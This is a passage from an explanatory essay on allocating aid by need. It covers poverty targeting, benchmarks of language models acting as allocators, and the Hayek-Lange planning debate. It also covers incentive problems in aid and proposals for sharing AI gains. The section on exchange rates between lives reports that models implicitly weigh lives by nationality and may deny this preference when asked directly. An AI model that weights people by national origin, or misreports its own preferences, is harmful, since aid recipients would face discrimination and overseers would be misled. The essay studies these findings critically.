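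A universal payment is most attractive where nearly everyone is poor, because there are few people to screen out. More than half of Togo's population lived below the international poverty line, so selecting the poorest 29 per cent mostly meant separating poor people from slightly poorer ones. In a displacement camp where everyone is short of food, an agency could reasonably give everyone the same ration and use the money saved on screening to buy more food.

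### Low consumption is not the same as need

Better data can reduce a model's errors in estimating consumption, but it cannot help when consumption is the wrong thing to estimate. Suppose two families each live on $1.50 per person per day, and one has a child who needs insulin. A perfect model of consumption would give both families the same score, although the family with that child has a larger need gap.

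The evidence from Bangladesh suggests that villagers and researchers had different ideas of need. Community meetings were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a widow or widower than another household with the same consumption and otherwise similar circumstances. Aiken and colleagues suggest that neighbours either knew about hardships the survey missed or cared about things other than consumption. Either would make the meetings look less accurate than they were, because the researchers counted choosing a destitute widow as a mistake if her household consumed slightly more than the cutoff. But this probably does not explain all of the meetings' low score, since they were only slightly better at identifying the households that considered themselves poor.

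A 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues shows how much the choice of what to predict can matter. It examined a widely used American program that selected patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores. The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The program predicted costs accurately for both groups, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

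Novissi's two phases also had different targets. The first was for people who had lost work in the lockdown, and the extension was for the poorest people. After a flood, these may be different families, since a shopkeeper who has lost everything may have looked comfortable in last month's phone records. Aiken and colleagues suggest training a model to find the people whose consumption has fallen furthest. Such a model would find the shopkeeper but could miss a family that was already destitute and had little left to lose.

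A fund that wanted to reduce hunger could instead train its model on direct measurements of harm, such as whether children are malnourished. These are closer to a need gap than household spending is. But a model trained only on children's weight would miss a hungry widow who lives alone. To include her, the fund would have to decide how much her hunger counts relative to a child's before training the model.

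## What language models do when they allocate

A fund that cannot agree on how much a widow's hunger should count relative to a child's could ask a language model. The model's answer will imply a weighting even if nobody chose one. Researchers have tried to uncover such weightings by having models divide work, judge shares of a treasure and choose between lives in different countries.

### Sharing work among twelve recipients

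*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models as allocators in a simulated community. Its 12 members were smaller language models of very unequal ability, and the scarce good was work. In each round, the allocator assigned a maths problem or a factual question to one member. If that member got it wrong, the allocator could pass it to another. The researchers grouped the tasks into 63 sets of 50 so that the same members tended to do well throughout a set. The allocator could therefore raise the community's output by giving work to the strongest members, or spread the work around so that everyone got a turn.

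Efficiency was the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them, and longer answers cost more. For inequality, the researchers used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. If n members have received x₁, x₂, … xₙ tasks, then

Gini = (sum of |xⱼ − xₖ| over all j and k) / (2 × n² × average number of tasks)

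Suppose four members share 12 tasks. If each gets three, all the differences are zero, and so is the Gini coefficient. If one gets nine and the others get one each, the differences add up to 48, counting each pair in both directions, and the coefficient is 48 / 96 = 0.5. The fairness score is 1 minus the coefficient, and the overall score is fairness multiplied by efficiency.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
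|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Simple rule: members with the best record so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the highest-scoring model | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.525 | 48.2 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

The models' average fairness score was 0.50. An allocator would get the same score by dividing the work equally among six members and giving the other six nothing. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean towards utilitarianism, accepting severe inequality to increase output.

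The results support only part of that conclusion. The models did produce a lot of inequality, but a committed utilitarian would have got much more output in return. Even the most efficient model scored 69, compared with 122 for the rule that favoured members with the best record. GPT-5 was only slightly more efficient than the rule that favoured whoever had been given the fewest tasks, and its allocation was far less equal. Random choice outscored 15 of the 20 models.

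Part of the explanation may be that some models trusted reputations too much. The allocators began with a rating of each member's general ability. Models that do well on a popular ranking of chat ability tended to keep following those ratings, even when members' results on the tasks contradicted them. An aid official would make a similar mistake by relying on a district's reputation for prosperity after a new survey found malnourished children there. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tied for first place on the chat ranking, came 13th and 19th as allocators. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the order matters less than the warning against choosing an allocator by its general reputation.

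The overall score also contains a value judgement. It multiplies fairness by efficiency, which was meant to stop an allocator from doing well on one at the expense of the other. But halving fairness while doubling efficiency leaves the overall score unchanged, which is how a rule with a fairness score of 0.25 scored higher overall than every model.

Small changes to the instructions changed the allocations. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of explanation per decision, its fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 shifted in the same direction. A fund that shortened a model's answers to save money could unintentionally change who gets help.

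The researchers also added four kinds of social pressure to the instructions of ten models. Promising rewards for equality and threatening penalties for inequality each raised the average fairness score by 0.08 and lowered efficiency by 6 to 7 points. Appeals to evidence and social norms raised the fairness score by 0.03, and presenting fairness as a value in its own right raised it by 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 changed most under threats. Its fairness score rose from 0.49 to 0.72, while its efficiency fell by about a quarter. Instructions can therefore easily correct a model's defaults, but they also give whoever writes them a good deal of power over the result.

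The benchmark does not test allocation by need, because none of the 12 members needed anything. Its Gini coefficient depends only on what each member received, so equal rations for two people would get a perfect fairness score even if one of them was far hungrier.

### Judging a share of the treasure

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with those of 150 people, most of them in the United States and Canada. Each person had imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten items, knew what every item was worth to them, and judged ten divisions. The researchers then put each person's questions to each model in the same order, which produced about 1,500 answers per model.

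In one example, the participant is one of four pirates dividing a treasure. The participant values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket, together worth $73 to them. A share is proportional if the recipient values it at no less than an equal fraction of the total. A quarter of $236 is $59, so this share is proportional. A division is envy-free if nobody values another person's bundle above their own, which is harder to achieve. The other three pirates hold items worth $163 to the participant, and one of them could have $90 worth, which is more than the participant's $73.

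When items cannot be divided, it may be impossible to meet either standard, so theorists also use weaker ones. One allows envy if removing a single item from the other person's bundle would end it. Another requires that each person get at least their maximin share, which is the most they could guarantee themselves by sorting the items into four piles and taking the least valuable pile.

The models' answers matched those of the paired person 55 to 67 per cent of the time. Larger models and those with stronger reasoning did no better. Phi-4, a small model, matched most often, while GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent one tested, matched 61 per cent of the time. Agreement was highest when the share was very small or very large, which is also when people agreed most with one another.

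Most models applied a stricter standard than people did. The table covers shares that were proportional or met one of two weaker standards.

| Share of divisions judged acceptable | People | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant sees only their own items | 80% | 36% | 33% | 33% |
| Participant sees how all the items were divided | 86% | 69% | 14% | 19% |

Across the experiment, about half the time people accepted shares that met only a weaker standard, while the models with advanced reasoning almost never did. Most models accepted envy-free divisions more often than people did.

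Han and colleagues warn that an allocator that is too strict about equality can harm the people it serves. Suppose three clinics must divide four generators. Either one clinic will get more than the others, or a generator will stay in the warehouse. If a model negotiated for each clinic and rejected every unequal offer, patients would go without power that their clinics would have accepted.

In one version of the experiment, participants also learned how the other pirates valued the bundles and could ask to swap. When a swap that benefited both sides was available, people chose one less than half the time, while every model did so more than 80 per cent of the time. Some people gave up value to help another pirate, which most models never did. Phi-4 and two Gemini models were also more likely than people to choose swaps that benefited only themselves. Such behaviour could be useful in a model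 that bargains for a poor community, but it is weak evidence of how a model would divide goods between other people, because an allocator has no share of its own to protect.

The wording of the question affected which standard the models applied. The researchers examined the written reasoning of three models. When these models had information only about their own share, they mostly checked whether it was worth a quarter of the total. When asked whether to keep the share or swap it, they usually considered only their own gain, unless the division was envy-free. When asked whether the share was acceptable, with everyone's valuations visible, they mostly checked for envy. Replacing the pirates with refugees, or the treasure with disaster relief, had no such consistent effect. A fund that uses a model to judge offers should therefore choose a standard of fairness and state it in the question.

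Han and colleagues trained two models further on the human answers to try to make them respond more like people. Phi-4 improved on questions about acceptable shares, but only by repeating the most common human answer whether or not the share was fair. Gemma 3's accuracy on questions about swaps fell by more than 40 per cent. The researchers blame the small amount of data and do not claim that such training can never work.

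More data would not help if training still rewarded only the most common answer. The model's answers would then give no sign that a minority disagreed. The same can happen with reward models.

Han and colleagues cite similar evidence from medicine, a 2025 study of kidney allocation in which models rarely expressed indecision between patients and further training also had mostly superficial effects. A doctor who finds two patients equally deserving can toss a coin, but if a model always picks one patient, the hospital may never learn that the case was close enough for a lottery.

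The treasure experiment leaves out need, merit and past disadvantage. Its pirates are not hungry, so a person who accepts a share worth $73 might judge a food ration quite differently.

### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, developed a way to estimate how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. It has four steps:

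1. Ask the model which of two states of the world it would prefer, such as one in which ten people in Japan are saved from a terminal illness or one in which 30 people in the United States are. Repeat this for many pairs, in both orders.
2. Give each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ² that best predict the model's choices. The chance of choosing x over y is Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ converts the result into a probability using a bell curve.
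3. For each country, fit the curve U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of people saved.
4. Find the numbers of people in two countries that have equal utility.

If a is the same for both countries, the last step means solving a ln N₁ + b₁ = a ln N₂ + b₂, which gives

N₂ / N₁ = e^((b₁ − b₂) / a)

With a = 1 and a difference in b of ln 2, the ratio is 2, so one life in the first country counts as two in the second. With a = 0.5, the same difference gives a ratio of 4. A slight preference for one country can therefore produce a large exchange rate if the model's choices respond only weakly to the number of people. If a differs between the countries, the rate also depends on how many lives are at stake.

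The curve also undervalues large rescues. Saving 100 people instead of ten adds only as much utility as saving ten instead of one, although it saves ten times as many additional lives. An allocator that followed the curve would make this mistake even if it treated every country alike.

The method gave an exchange rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Lives in the United States also ranked below lives in China, which ranked below lives in Pakistan. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such a preference when asked directly. A fund that used these exchange rates would discriminate by national origin, which human rights law forbids.

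Critics objected that the prompt did not say that choosing one group meant letting the other die, so the model's answers might reflect which piece of news was better or more surprising. One critic reran the published code with the original wording and got a rate of 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life. When each option also said that the people in the other group would die, the rate fell to 1.7. The study's lead researcher replied that the questions were meant to compare whole states of the world, but accepted that they should have made this clearer. He added that letting the model reason before it answered brought the rates much closer to one to one.

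Even a rate of 1.7 would matter in practice, since a fund that applied it would save ten Japanese people rather than 15 Americans. But the criticism is strong enough that nobody should treat "ten to one" as a fixed fact about the model.

Newer models' exchange rates are unstable too. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) applied the forced-choice method to five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in 2026. The models compared 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented in seven world regions, sums of money and animals rescued. They made these comparisons either with no stated task or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

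The broad order hardly changed between settings. Saving lives ranked above receiving money, which ranked above going into debt. The average correlation between the rankings in different settings was 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings. But 61 per cent of outcomes changed position significantly between at least two settings, and the rankings of human lives and of animals were among the least stable.

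Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, Trhlik and colleagues calculated exchange rates as the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, with the utility of "no change" set to zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. For a tenth of pairs, the rate varied by a factor of more than 20, but these ratios are unstable when an outcome's utility is close to zero, so the median is more reliable. The monetary value of a human life varied by a factor of nearly two.

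Oddly, when the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from modifying itself above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. When the task was a news article or a Reddit post, or when no task was stated, it ranked this below preventing a death in every region.

In a separate experiment, the same five models compared 15 countries on traits such as culture and democracy. With no stated task, all five ranked richer countries higher than they did on average across the settings, so omitting the task does not make a test neutral. The task also mattered much more than the wording. For one model, changing the task produced significant differences in 37 per cent of comparisons, compared with 10 per cent for paraphrasing the question.

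Suppose a fund can save either 100 people in one country or 150 in another, and a model counts a life in the first country as between 1 and 2.47 lives in the second, depending on the document it is writing. The model would favour the 150 in some documents and the 100 in others. If the fund could save 300 people in the second country, the model would favour them in every document. The fund could accept only recommendations that hold in every document, as in the partial rankings discussed earlier. But it would be simpler and safer to write down that every life counts the same, and not leave the weights to a model.

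*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) reports that models recommend different compensation for a one-hour delay depending on the country, and that some models are much more sensitive to wording than others. The study leaves open whether the differences between countries are unfair, because wages and living costs vary. The reason for these differences matters to a fund that allocates by need, because adjusting payments for local prices helps people meet the same needs in different places, whereas adjusting them for wages would give the most money to people who are already better off.

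### A model trained on choices about aid

AllotNet, which Nowak presented in November 2026, is meant to learn from people's judgements about aid instead of from general text. It is not a language model, and it has 23,550 adjustable numbers, while large language models have billions. The data would come from an online study in English, Russian, Spanish, French, Arabic and Portuguese. Each participant works through 27 dilemmas in which the budget is too small to help everyone. Participants choose whom to help and can sometimes split the money or refuse all the options. Software scores each option on seven criteria, which participants cannot see while deciding.

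AllotNet combines eight sets of weights on these criteria and on other features, such as which group a recipient belongs to. It uses a participant's language, country and other details to estimate how much each set of weights applies to them. Apart from a small correction, an option's score is

score = g₁ × (score under the first set) + … + g₈ × (score under the eighth set)

where g₁ to g₈ are the participant's shares of each set and add up to one. Suppose that one set counts only how severe a need is and another counts only how many people the aid reaches. Food for a camp scores 9 for severity and 2 for reach, while a vaccination campaign scores 4 and 8. For a participant who is 70 per cent severity and 30 per cent reach, food scores 6.9 and vaccination 5.2. For one who is 40 per cent severity and 60 per cent reach, vaccination wins by 6.4 to 4.8.

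This preserves disagreements that a single reward model would average away. But when AllotNet plans aid for real households, it applies the same weights to all of them, and Nowak leaves the final decision on those weights to a person. Somebody therefore still has to decide how to combine conflicting views.

For each household, the planning program compares up to 81 aid packages that differ in size, length, frequency and form. It predicts how much of the household's weighted need each package would meet, then selects packages, starting with those that meet the most need per dollar, until the money runs out. This procedure can put the most vulnerable people last, even though Nowak warns against the "cold logic" of finding them too expensive to help. He acknowledges that the program does not select households in order of need. A human reviewer can change the result, but would have to notice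 which households were missing.

There is no evidence yet that AllotNet captures anyone's values. Nowak generated 104 million responses from an invented population with known preferences and tested whether the model could recover those preferences. It passed all 16 checks, although he concedes that two were weaker than their titles suggest. The checks show that the software can find the kinds of pattern he put into the data. Before launch, the study had only 206 responses from 12 people, which he set aside as internal tests.

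Nowak is the only author and funds the study himself. In the ethics application, he declares a conflict of interest because he plans to build an allocation system. The seven criteria will remain secret until August 2030 so that participants cannot learn how the study scores their choices. This is sensible in an experiment, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the criteria are right until then. An agency that used the system before then could not properly explain its decisions to the households it ranked. The six languages also leave out Somali and Chichewa, so many people in Somalia and Malawi could not take part in their own language.

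### From test answers to real allocations

The language models' choices in these tests did not affect any family's food. A working system would use field reports, budgets and an agency's rules, and staff might overrule it. Its allocations could therefore be better or worse than the models' answers to short questions suggest.

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether forced choices predict other answers. They asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and compared the replies with the utilities they had estimated. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Forced choices therefore help predict what a model will write in other contexts, but far from perfectly. The test also doesn't show whether they predict how a model would manage a food budget over several months, which is a very different task from naming a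 painting.

Failures in a simulation are more informative than successes. If adding one threat can change how a model shares out work, an agency has good reason to expect its own instructions to affect allocation too. A model that passes the same test may still fail on documents very different from the test questions.

A fund could learn more by testing a model on its own past applications. It could submit each application twice, changing only the name of the country, and see whether the recommended amount changed. A country's name can imply relevant facts, such as transport costs or the presence of other donors, so the fund would need to state these facts in both versions. It could also repeat the test in each format its staff use, from a short email to a full report.

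The fund should compare the model's recommendations with those of a simple rule, such as helping the people with the largest need gaps first. In Shi and colleagues' benchmark, two rules, each short enough to state in one sentence, scored higher than every model. If the same happened with real applications, the fund could use the model to extract figures from reports and then apply the written rule to those figures to make the allocation.

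Past applications cannot show how people will behave once they know a model is reading. Real applicants, unlike the simulated recipients, can exaggerate their needs or copy phrases that won money for others. Agencies with staff who write fluent English would probably learn to do this sooner than a village committee applying for the first time.

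## Who would run a global allocation, and how its errors would be corrected

Any distant allocator has to act on reports that it cannot easily check, and agencies exploit this weakness when they learn which phrases win money from a model. Economists spent much of the twentieth century arguing over whether one planning board could run a whole economy, which is a larger version of the same problem.

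### Lange's planning board and Hayek's objection

One argument for a central allocator is that separate agencies coordinate poorly. Ten charities working alone may all send food to the camp beside the airport and none to the camp across the river. A single allocator can compare the two camps and hire one fleet of trucks for both. It can also move resources to people who have nothing to trade, which markets do not do by themselves.

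The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that central planning could not work. If nobody traded factories and machines, they would have no market prices, and planners could not compare the costs of different ways of making something. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 with a method of trial and error. A planning board announces a price for each good, raises it when people ask for more than there is, and lowers it when some is left over. Suppose the board prices rice at 10 and people ask for 120 tonnes when only 100 exist. At 12 they ask for 105, and at 13 for 100, so the board settles on 13.

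Three decades later, Lange thought computers had made even this procedure old-fashioned. He now answered his critics with "so what's the trouble?", saying a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. But he accepted that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that socialist countries should keep selling consumer goods through markets.

Hayek (1945) objected on different grounds in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, arguing that solving the equations is the easy part because they assume that somebody already has all the data. Much useful knowledge is local and short-lived, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics cannot convey it, because they lump together goods that differ in place and quality. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who can learn what he needs to know about the rest of the world from prices.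 If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without having to know why the price rose.

Hayek later added that competition creates some of this knowledge. Nobody knows whether Somali shopkeepers would pay for solar-powered refrigerators until a trader tries to sell them some, so a planner cannot collect that information in advance.

Hayek's argument is strong on production, but prices are a poor guide to need. Sen found that food prices hardly rose during the 1973 famine in the Ethiopian province of Wollo, because starving people had no money to bid them up. Some food left the province for buyers elsewhere. Hayek's argument therefore counts more against a fund that tries to choose everybody's goods than against one that gives people money according to need and lets them choose what to buy. Where the shops have no food, the fund would still have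 to send it.

Feeding America, a network of American food banks, found a way to combine the two approaches. Until 2005, its headquarters assigned donated truckloads by a formula based on need. Headquarters did not know what each food bank had in stock, so it might offer potatoes to one that already had plenty. It then began giving each food bank an allowance of artificial money, with more for those serving more poor people, and local staff chose which loads to bid for. Canice Prendergast, one of the economists who designed the scheme, reports that food banks could then concentrate on getting the food they lacked.

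### What better computation answers

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens two obstacles Hayek described. It can turn local know-how into data that a headquarters can copy, and it can process far more data than any committee could. Their examples come mostly from stores. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers rather than store managers came to decide what each store would stock.

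They express the argument in a model of a headquarters and N local managers. The coordination multiplier λ is how many times more a local manager's effort is worth when the centre directs everything together. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the value of that effort that a manager could achieve alone, and K is the number of local operations that the centre can keep track of. If the managers are alike, central control produces more in total whenever

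λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

Suppose there are ten districts and α is 0.2. If the centre can follow only five of them, coordination has to make local effort about 2.5 times as valuable before the formula guarantees that central control is better. If AI lets the centre follow all ten, the threshold falls to about 1.24.

The formula applies only if the centre can obtain the local knowledge. If it cannot, the model implies that control should be local, as Hayek argued. Another limitation is that the model compares total output, which can rise while the hungriest district gets less.

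Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several exceptions, including rare cases, where AI systems do worse because there is little past data, and turbulent times, when local decisions may be better. A famine or a war is both rare and turbulent, so these exceptions cover much of what a humanitarian fund does. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, adds that AI could also give local people the expertise that headquarters have in forecasting and supply chains, so a local restaurant owner with a capable AI system might no longer need a head office. A village committee could likewise plan its own food deliveries, provided it could afford the system and had an internet connection.

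Language models do overcome one limit that Hayek saw in statistics. A driver can report in his own words that a bridge is down but that a cousin's boats could carry 40 sacks, and a model can use this without first fitting it into a category. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025) reports that models asked to divide a public budget could infer a community's preferences from plain-language statements, or from demographic facts alone, such as age, education and location. But an inference from demographic facts is a guess based on what similar people want, so it would leave out local details like the cousin's boats.

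People also have to keep gathering local knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use a mathematical model to show how accurate AI advice could undermine this. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) explains that people who study their own problem also add to the general knowledge that others draw on. If AI advice is good enough, they stop studying, and in the worst case the shared knowledge disappears. The result is theoretical, but an aid agency that stopped sending people to villages because its model was usually right would run this risk.

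*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of planning and markets. It simulates invented economies with 150 industries and scores welfare loss by combining shortages, inequality, corruption and other harms. The planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary market and 0.27 for an improved one. After a fuel and transport shock, the planner left 8 per cent of essential demand unmet and the ordinary market left 78 per cent.

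Fernández Salguero himself warns against reading this as a victory for planning. The simulation assigned 140 firms at random to 150 industries, so in a typical run 61 industries had no firm, and no new firm could enter. The planner knew which industries depended on which others and received an average of the hidden local information that Hayek thought nobody could collect. The program also set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero. The simulation does show that calculation is no longer the obstacle, since solving a network of 2,600 industries took less than a hundredth of a second.

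*Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) points out that the information for collective decisions is nearly always spread across a population, even when one body does the computing. In an election, for example, voters hold the information and a commission counts the votes. A fund could likewise use central computers to process information from local sources, but it would then depend on what those sources chose to report.

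### Overstating need and supplying less

If a district gets more food when it reports more hunger, its officials have a reason to overstate it. The vaccine alliance Gavi had a similar problem when it paid governments for each additional child they vaccinated. In 2008, Stephen Lim and colleagues compared the governments' reports with household surveys. The reports implied that 13.9 million additional children had been vaccinated, but the surveys supported only 7.4 million.

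Households also respond to how need is measured. Colombia ranked families by a poverty score, and Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that suspiciously many scores fell just below the cut-off once local officials had learned the formula. In Indonesia, families who were asked about flat-screen televisions for a poverty census reported owning fewer of them, but television sales did not fall, so the families were under-reporting what they owned.

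Rules that make it safe to report preferences honestly do not solve this, because a claim of need is about facts rather than preferences. The fund can check those facts, but each way of checking has a drawback.

| Remedy | How it discourages false reports | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent surveys | The fund stops relying on the claimant's word | Money and time, and surveyors cannot reach some war zones |
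| Audits with penalties | Lying becomes a bad bet | Penalties fall on poor people |
| Requiring effort to claim | Better-off people do not bother | Sick and busy people also drop out |
| A secret formula | Nobody knows which answer to change | Nobody can check the formula or appeal against it |
| Equal payments to all in an area | A false report gains nothing | Less for each person in need |

Penalties have limited use against false claims. Suppose a false claim brings a family 100 dollars and auditors check one claim in 20. A family that lies keeps the money 19 times out of 20, so the penalty would have to exceed 1,900 dollars to make lying unprofitable on average. A hungry family cannot pay that. The fund could stop the family's food instead, but this would create the need that the fund exists to meet. If a minister has inflated the figures, cutting the country's aid punishes people who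 never lied. In Fernández Salguero's simulation, penalties made exaggeration unprofitable on average and auditors caught 91 per cent of it. But he notes that the penalty was designed to grow steeply with the size of the lie. The simulation also leaves out the risk that a fined family would starve.

Requiring people to make a small effort to apply can help direct aid to the poor. In another Indonesian experiment, Vivi Alatas and colleagues had people apply for cash in person rather than wait for officials to list them. Richer people mostly stayed away, and the money reached poorer households. But if applying required a long walk, it could exclude people in need, such as a disabled widow.

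Aid can also weaken the incentive to produce. If a farming family needs 2,000 kilocalories per person per day and the fund tops up its harvest to that level, any extra food the family grows below that level reduces its aid by the same amount.

| Food the family grows | Aid that fills the gap | Family's total | Aid reduced by half of what it grows | Family's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
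| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

A family whose gap the fund always fills ends up with 2,000 kilocalories however hard it works. Withdrawing aid more slowly restores the reward for growing food, but the fund then also feeds families that can already meet their needs. Under this schedule, it would give some aid to every family that grew less than 4,000 kilocalories.

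In practice, people seem to work more than this arithmetic suggests. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues re-examined seven randomised trials of government cash programmes in six developing countries and found no consistent sign that recipients worked less. But those programmes did not cut aid by a dollar for every dollar earned, so they are evidence for withdrawing aid gradually, not for filling gaps exactly.

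Producers respond more strongly if their surplus is taken. After 1918 the Soviet government seized whatever grain peasants had beyond a set allowance, and the peasants sowed less. In 1921 it switched to a tax and let them sell what was left after paying it. A global allocator that depended on the world's farmers and drug makers would also need to give them a reason to produce a surplus, either by paying them for it or by taxing them at a rate they knew in advance.

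Governments may also do less when they expect help, because a donor who will always step in gives them less reason to avoid needing it. The American economist James Buchanan called this the Samaritan's dilemma. Chunling Lu and colleagues estimated in 2010 that each dollar of health aid to a government led it to cut its own health spending by between $0.43 and $1.14. Other researchers later found that the estimate depended heavily on doubtful data. A fund can ask governments to match its money, but the poorest governments cannot, and people in need lose out when a government fails to do so.

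### What would stay scarce

Marx expected distribution by need to become possible only under abundance, and some people now expect advanced AI to provide that abundance. Food, medicine and housing might become very cheap if machines could do most work, including building more machines. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes similarly suggested that humanity might solve its economic problem within a century. He made an exception for needs that people feel only when they compare themselves with others, because the desire to be ahead has no limit.

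Low food production is already only a small part of the problem of hunger. The world's farms supply nearly 3,000 kilocalories per person per day, but many hungry people can't afford food or live where soldiers block the roads. Cheaper food would help the first group a great deal but do little for a besieged town, unless the technology that made food cheaper also made sieges harder to maintain.

Some goods stay scarce however rich people become. Suppose two families want the same flat beside a hospital, and one earns twice as much as the other. If AI makes both families ten times as rich, the richer one can still outbid the other, and the rent rises. Taller buildings and faster trains can bring more homes within reach of the hospital, but not everyone can live next door to it.

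In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch described goods as positional when their value depends on how one person's share compares with other people's. Status is the purest case, since not everyone can be more admired than average. Political power is also positional, because when one group gains votes or influence over a decision, the others' share falls. Attention is partly positional. An AI tutor could give every child in Malawi patient lessons, which no budget could pay for today, but a small child also needs a particular adult who cares for her, and that adult has limited time.

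Most basic needs are for goods whose supply can grow, so abundance would remove many of a fund's hardest choices. Medical care is an exception if new treatments keep appearing. The remaining conflicts would be over land, status and power, which a list of needs was never meant to settle, and over who owns the machines that produce these goods.

### Sharing the gains of AI across countries

Abundance in the countries that own AI companies would not feed people in Sudan unless some of it reached them. Several proposals would spread the gains, and they differ most in who would have to agree to them.

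In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits that amounted to a noticeable share of world output. In one illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between that level and 1 per cent of world output, and 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent. If world output is 120 trillion dollars a year, a company earning 240 billion would give 1.2 billion. One earning 2.2 trillion would give about 211 billion, more than all official development aid in 2025.

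Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in 2021 that the United States tax large companies and private land at 2.5 per cent of their value each year and pay the proceeds to its adult citizens. This would share the gains widely, but only within one rich country.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | AI companies with enormous profits | Humanity in general, by a method still to be chosen | The companies, before they are that rich |
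| National equity fund | Large companies and landowners | Adult citizens of one country | That country's legislature |
| Coordinated minimum tax | Multinational companies | The governments that collect it | The governments of most large economies |
| AI gains as common property | Whoever earns them | All countries, with priority for poor ones | Nearly every state, including the leaders in AI |

The last two have precedents. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to tax large multinationals at 15 per cent or more. The agreement does not direct the revenue to poor countries, and in 2025 the G7 governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from parts of it. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind and set up an authority to share the proceeds. The United States never ratified the convention, and the authority has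 had no proceeds to share because no commercial mining has taken place so far.

Both examples suggest that the states with the most to lose can weaken a scheme by staying out. Consent is therefore easiest to get early, while nobody knows which companies or countries will be rich, which is the best argument for the windfall clause. Its weakness is enforcement, because a company with profits of 2 trillion dollars could afford to fight the promise in court for years, or could persuade its government to cancel it.

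The recipients would have to consent as well. A government might refuse money that goes directly to its citizens, and citizens might object if the money went to their government instead. A payment that people can decline raises few problems of consent, but a system that replaced local markets or a national health service would need the agreement of the people who depended on them.

### One body in control of food

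A single body that supplied everyone's food could punish anyone by withholding it. Leon Trotsky, a leader of the Russian Revolution whom Stalin had exiled, saw this danger in a state that was the only employer. In 1937 he wrote that the old rule that those who do not work shall not eat had been replaced by "who does not obey shall not eat." People who depended on such a body would be in the position of Shue's labourer, who could vote only as long as his employer tolerated it, except that they could not look for another supplier.

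AI could remove an old check on such a body. A planner who wanted to starve a rebellious province used to need thousands of clerks and drivers, some of whom would leak or refuse the order. An automated system needs far fewer people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power.

The best evidence on what prevents such abuse comes from the country comparisons behind Sen's claim that democracies with a free press avoid famine. In the early 1980s food output fell by 17 per cent in Botswana and 38 per cent in Zimbabwe, but neither had a famine. Both held contested elections at the time, and their governments had put relief programmes in place because ignoring the hungry was politically too risky. In Sudan and Ethiopia, which were dictatorships, food output fell by only 11 or 12 per cent, and great numbers of people starved.

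During China's famine of 1958 to 1961, which killed tens of millions of people, local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, and there was no free press to expose the false reports. According to Sen, the government came to believe that it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. People seeking aid may instead exaggerate hunger, so an allocator cannot assume that reports always err in the same direction.

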